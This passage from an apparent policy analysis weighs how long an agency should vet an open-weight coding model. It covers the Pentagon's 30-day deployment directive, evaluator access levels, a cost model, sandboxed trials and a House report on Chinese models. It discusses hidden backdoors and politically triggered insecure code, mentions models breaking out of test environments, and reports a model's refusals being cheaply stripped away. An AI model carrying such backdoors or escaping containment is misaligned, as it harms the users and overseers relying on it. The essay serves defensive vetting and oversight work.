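Every extra condition the agency tests takes time, and its old payment software still needs maintenance in the meantime. A tester can always find another language, tool or customer name to try, so somebody has to decide when to stop.

### The 30-day directive

On January 9, the US Secretary of War sent senior Pentagon leaders a memo setting out the department's AI strategy (US Department of War, 2026). Under the strategy, the department's Chief Digital and AI Office must arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be "deployed within 30 days of public release". This is to be "a primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that can't meet the deadline may lose the sale even if its model is better.

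The memo protects little of the testing that might slow this down. It lists test and evaluation among the blockers to eliminate, along with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that don't come from statute, so any testing that Congress has ordered stays. The one new test before purchase is a set of benchmarks for "model objectivity", due within 90 days. It concerns ideological bias in a model's answers, not hidden capabilities.

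The other measurements, such as how quickly units deploy a model and how much they use it, begin after deployment. The Secretary also wants feedback from operators within days. Operators would soon notice a model that does its job badly, but they wouldn't notice a backdoor whose trigger hasn't appeared.

The memo requires program managers to buy systems whose parts other companies can replace without the main contractor's help. This requirement is meant to speed up upgrades, but it may also improve safety, because the same design would let the department remove a faulty model quickly.

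The Secretary justifies the hurry by arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't quite behave as intended. Waiting does have risks. An organisation that waits keeps using an older model, or none, and makes the mistakes that come with that. Attackers can also use a new open-weight model the day it appears, while a defender is still testing it.

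But the memo estimates neither risk, so nobody can check the comparison. It could hold for an army that expects a rival to move first, but not for an agency that would only fix its payment software a few weeks later. A deployment deadline also does not settle what the model may access on its first day.

### How long evaluations take

The European code's 20 business days amount to 28 calendar days. If testing starts on the day of release, that leaves two of the Pentagon's 30 days for everything else.

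CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated July 8, 22 days after the model's release, but it cites a figure from July 17. A recipient with a deadline 30 days after release would have had eight days to act if the assessment came out on July 8, and none if it came out on July 17.

UK AISI and CAISI published their partial assessment of Kimi K3 before Moonshot uploaded the weights, so anyone who downloaded them had access to independent results from the first day. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* dates the upload to July 27.

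Better access can make up for some of the lost time. Charnock and colleagues point out that token probabilities give steadier estimates from fewer samples. A developer's own test records also help outsiders interpret what they find, though a team with only a few days may not have time to read them. And no amount of documentation replaces access to the model's internals in a search for backdoors. They propose three levels of access:

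| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Where it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

They also acknowledge that longer evaluations take up the time of the developer's staff, who have to supervise the outside evaluators, and may delay the release. If the developer keeps changing the model in the meantime, the evaluators may test a version quite different from the one customers receive.

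Developers also restrict access because they fear leaks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the severity of seven security risks under each of six kinds of evaluator access. The risks include model theft and access that continues after the evaluation ends. The paper, which drew on 39 experts and was written for the British defence think tank RUSI, also assigns safeguards to the developer, the evaluator or both. If the industry agreed on such a framework, developers and evaluators could spend less time negotiating each evaluation. Google supported the project, which covers only closed models and leaves out testing by government regulators.

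A recipient with open weights has most of the model access that these proposals ask developers to grant, but it may lack the training records, staff and time. The blue team in the auditing game had 240 person-hours for five models and classified only two correctly.

### What two weeks of vetting is worth

The agency can put the cost of waiting and the benefit of vetting in the same units. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 0.5 percent chance that its coding model has a harmful hidden behaviour, that the behaviour would cause a loss of $20 million, and that two weeks of vetting would catch 40 percent of such cases. Then

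value of vetting = chance of harmful behaviour × share caught × loss

= 0.005 × 0.4 × $20 million = $40,000

If each day without the model costs the agency $5,000, a two-week wait costs $70,000, which is more than the vetting is worth. If the loss would instead be $200 million, the vetting is worth $400,000 and the agency should wait. The value of the vetting equals the cost of waiting when the loss would be $35 million.

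The formula leaves out the testers' pay and the cost of false alarms. If vetting wrongly flags 10 percent of clean models and each flag takes another two weeks to resolve, the average cost rises by about $7,000. The formula also assumes that catching the behaviour prevents the entire loss.

The 0.5 percent is the least reliable number, because nobody has measured how often something harmful is hidden in suppliers' models. At 1 percent, the vetting would be worth $80,000 and the agency should wait even with $20 million at stake, so the calculation can't settle a case this close.

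The agency could also stop partway. Early tests usually find more per day than later ones, so suppose the first three days catch 25 percent of cases and the next eleven catch another 15 percent:

| Stage of vetting | Cost of delay | Value if the loss is $20 million | Value if the loss is $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 days | $15,000 | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| Next 11 days | $55,000 | $15,000 | $150,000 |

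The agency should start work after three days of testing if $20 million is at stake, but finish the two weeks of testing if $200 million is at stake.

### Starting with limited permissions

The agency could make limited use of the model during the two weeks of vetting. The model would work on an isolated copy of the payment software with made-up records, and a programmer would review every change before it goes live. If this gives the agency 70 percent of the benefit, waiting costs $1,500 a day, or $21,000 in all. If the limits also keep any loss below $1 million, the risk during those weeks adds at most 0.005 × $1 million = $5,000. The total of $26,000 is less than the $40,000 that vetting is worth, so the full two weeks are now worthwhile even with $20 million at stake.

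The limits help only if they hold, though. A tired reviewer can miss a subtle flaw, and models have already broken out of test environments that people thought were closed. Two weeks without a problem also prove little about behaviour that appears only with real records or full permissions. The agency should keep the limits until the vetting is complete, even if nothing has gone wrong.

It may be better to keep some of the limits permanently. In the example, vetting misses 60 percent of harmful cases, which leaves an expected loss of $60,000. Limits that halve the possible loss would save $30,000 of that, nearly as much as the vetting saved.

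### When updates make results expire

A test result applies only to the version that the tester examined. If the $20 million is the expected loss over a year of use, and the supplier replaces the model after three months, the vetting protects the agency for only a quarter of the year and is worth $10,000. The agency would then have to vet the next version. Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, released Composer 2 in March 2026, and by July Moonshot had released Kimi K3, the successor to the Kimi model that Composer 2 was built on.

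Waiting for an update usually costs less than waiting for a first model, because the agency can keep using the old version. If the new version would be worth an extra $500 a day, a two-week delay costs $7,000, which is less than the $10,000 the vetting is worth. If the host withdraws the old version on the day the new one arrives, the cost returns to $70,000. The agency's contract should therefore require the host to keep the old version available while the agency tests the new one.

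The agency can rerun its own maintenance tests on each version in a day or so and save the longer investigation for bigger changes. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest less access for minor updates. However, the supplier's description of an update is a poor guide to how much the model has changed, because even light fine-tuning can restore suppressed abilities.

Open weights offer a way around this problem. A downloaded copy stays the same until the recipient changes it, and the developer can't withdraw it. The recipient can test the model for as long as it likes and test it again later with a better scanner, which an outside evaluator with a week's access to a closed model can't do. An agency whose payment software changes slowly therefore has a strong reason to prefer a model it can download.

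But someone has to pay for the later tests, and other work can easily take priority. If the model is already in full use, a flaw found after a year could have been causing damage all that time. A frozen copy also keeps its known faults and falls behind newer models, which is why the Secretary of War doesn't want "models that are months or years old". The argument also doesn't help a customer whose host can change the model it serves, whatever happens to the public weights.

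### What three companies told Congress

On November 20, 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation took seven months and drew on documents and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb disclosed that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day, and another summarises about 250,000 cases and calls. At those volumes, a fault that affects 1 request in 10,000 would appear about 8 times a day in the assistant and 25 times in the summaries.

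IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the models run on servers in the United States, and that the committees accept this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Hosting the models there does not change behaviour stored in the weights. Airbnb says its AI work runs overwhelmingly on American models, according to HeadTopics' *Trump administration weighs requiring US firms to disclose Chinese AI model use*.

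Anysphere's case shows how a recipient can lose the benefit of other people's tests when it doesn't know which base model it is using. The committees found that the public learned of Composer 2's Chinese base only after an independent developer identified it. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) likewise reports that the company disclosed the base after the release. A customer vetting Composer 2 before its base was known would have had no reason to look up evaluations of Kimi, the base model. Anysphere has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

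DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one, which is embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses to different models almost immediately. The time needed to switch matters as much as the length of the tests. If a recipient can switch models in a day, a flaw it missed has less time to do harm, so the recipient can spend less time vetting.

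The committees' chairmen compare the spread of these models to the spread of network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The comparison fits DoorDash's embedded model much better than the models DoorDash could replace immediately.

The report's fifth and last finding is that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This rests partly on research into models that write insecure code in response to political triggers. A standard coding benchmark would miss this behaviour because its tasks don't mention a customer. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the report's account of the risks "a bit handwavy" and objects that any AI system may have security problems that are hard to detect.

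Uren is right that the finding doesn't single out Chinese models, but any recipient could test for insecure code of this kind by changing the customer's name. Uren is reassured by the precautions DoorDash described. The company checks model files against their hashes, accepts only secure file formats, uses overlapping guardrails and treats a model's output and proposed actions as untrusted. These measures limit the harm from a flaw whether or not a test would have found it.

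The committees group some of their recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several that fit it: a standard for where models come from, an AI bill of materials and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. Cursor's customers would have learned about Kimi from the first two. The third would give small recipients results they couldn't produce themselves, provided the evaluators tested the version those recipients use.

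The Trump administration has considered a narrower measure that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes the aim as discouraging use of the models without imposing new restrictions. Customers who read that a company uses Qwen would not learn which version it uses or what the model can access.

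### Blocking suppliers that testing can't clear

The chairmen also want the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. An order made public in October 2026 had already excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian systems.

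Weak tests are an argument for a ban. Suppose the agency believes that a distrusted supplier's model has a 5 percent chance of hiding something harmful and a trusted supplier's has a 0.5 percent chance. If both pass tests that catch 40 percent of such cases, the chances fall only to about 3 percent and 0.3 percent. The distrusted model is still ten times as risky, almost entirely because of what the agency believed before testing. The gap could be wider, because a supplier that means harm can prepare its model for the tests. More testing with the same methods wouldn't help much, so the agency might as well save the time and buy elsewhere.

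The argument depends on the 5 percent figure, which is a judgement about the supplier, and the insecure-code studies don't show whether it is right. A trusted supplier may also pass on a backdoor unknowingly, and the same tests would miss it.

Banning Chinese models would also be expensive, since the House report found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when customers buy access through a service. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of companies' AI use through OpenRouter, so a ban would disrupt systems that already work. It would also be hard to enforce against derivatives like Composer 2 unless suppliers had to disclose what those derivatives were built from.

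A ban on adoption wouldn't affect some of the harm described in the House report. The chairmen cite breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. They also warn about a model from Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, that can build complete exploits by itself. That model's refusal rate fell from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent after changes that cost an estimated $4,400. Attackers can download such a model whether or not the agency uses it. These threats are reasons to strengthen the agency's defences, but they have little bearing on which model it should buy.

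### Matching the vetting to the job

In a July 2026 letter to DoorDash, quoted by the House Committee on Homeland Security, the chairmen had described a less sweeping approach, calling for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications". Even their proposed bans partly follow this idea, since they cover government work and critical infrastructure but not every company that summarises customer calls.

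The cost calculation supports matching the vetting to the use, because the possible loss varies so much between jobs. The agency could let its coding model explain old programs to staff after a few days of tests. If the model writes changes that a programmer reviews, the agency should also compare the code it writes with and without the agency's name in the prompt. Before the model changes live payment software by itself, the agency should complete the full vetting, including training a copy on hacking tasks if it can get the weights. The agency could hold a distrusted supplier to a stricter standard at each step, or ban its models from changing live payment software by themselves.

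This approach can fail when a model's job changes after its approval. A tool that explains code becomes more useful when it can open the files, and more useful still when it can correct them. Each change may look too small to justify another two weeks of vetting. Low-risk uses can also share a weakness. If ten minor tools run on the same derivative, one trigger could affect all ten on the same day, and nobody will have vetted the model for a loss of that size.

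The agency should therefore tie the approval to what the model can access rather than to the project's name. An account approved for explaining code should have no password for the payment system, and a request for one should start the next stage of vetting. The agency also needs a single list of every tool that uses each model, so that it can add up the possible losses and switch off all the tools together if it finds a problem.
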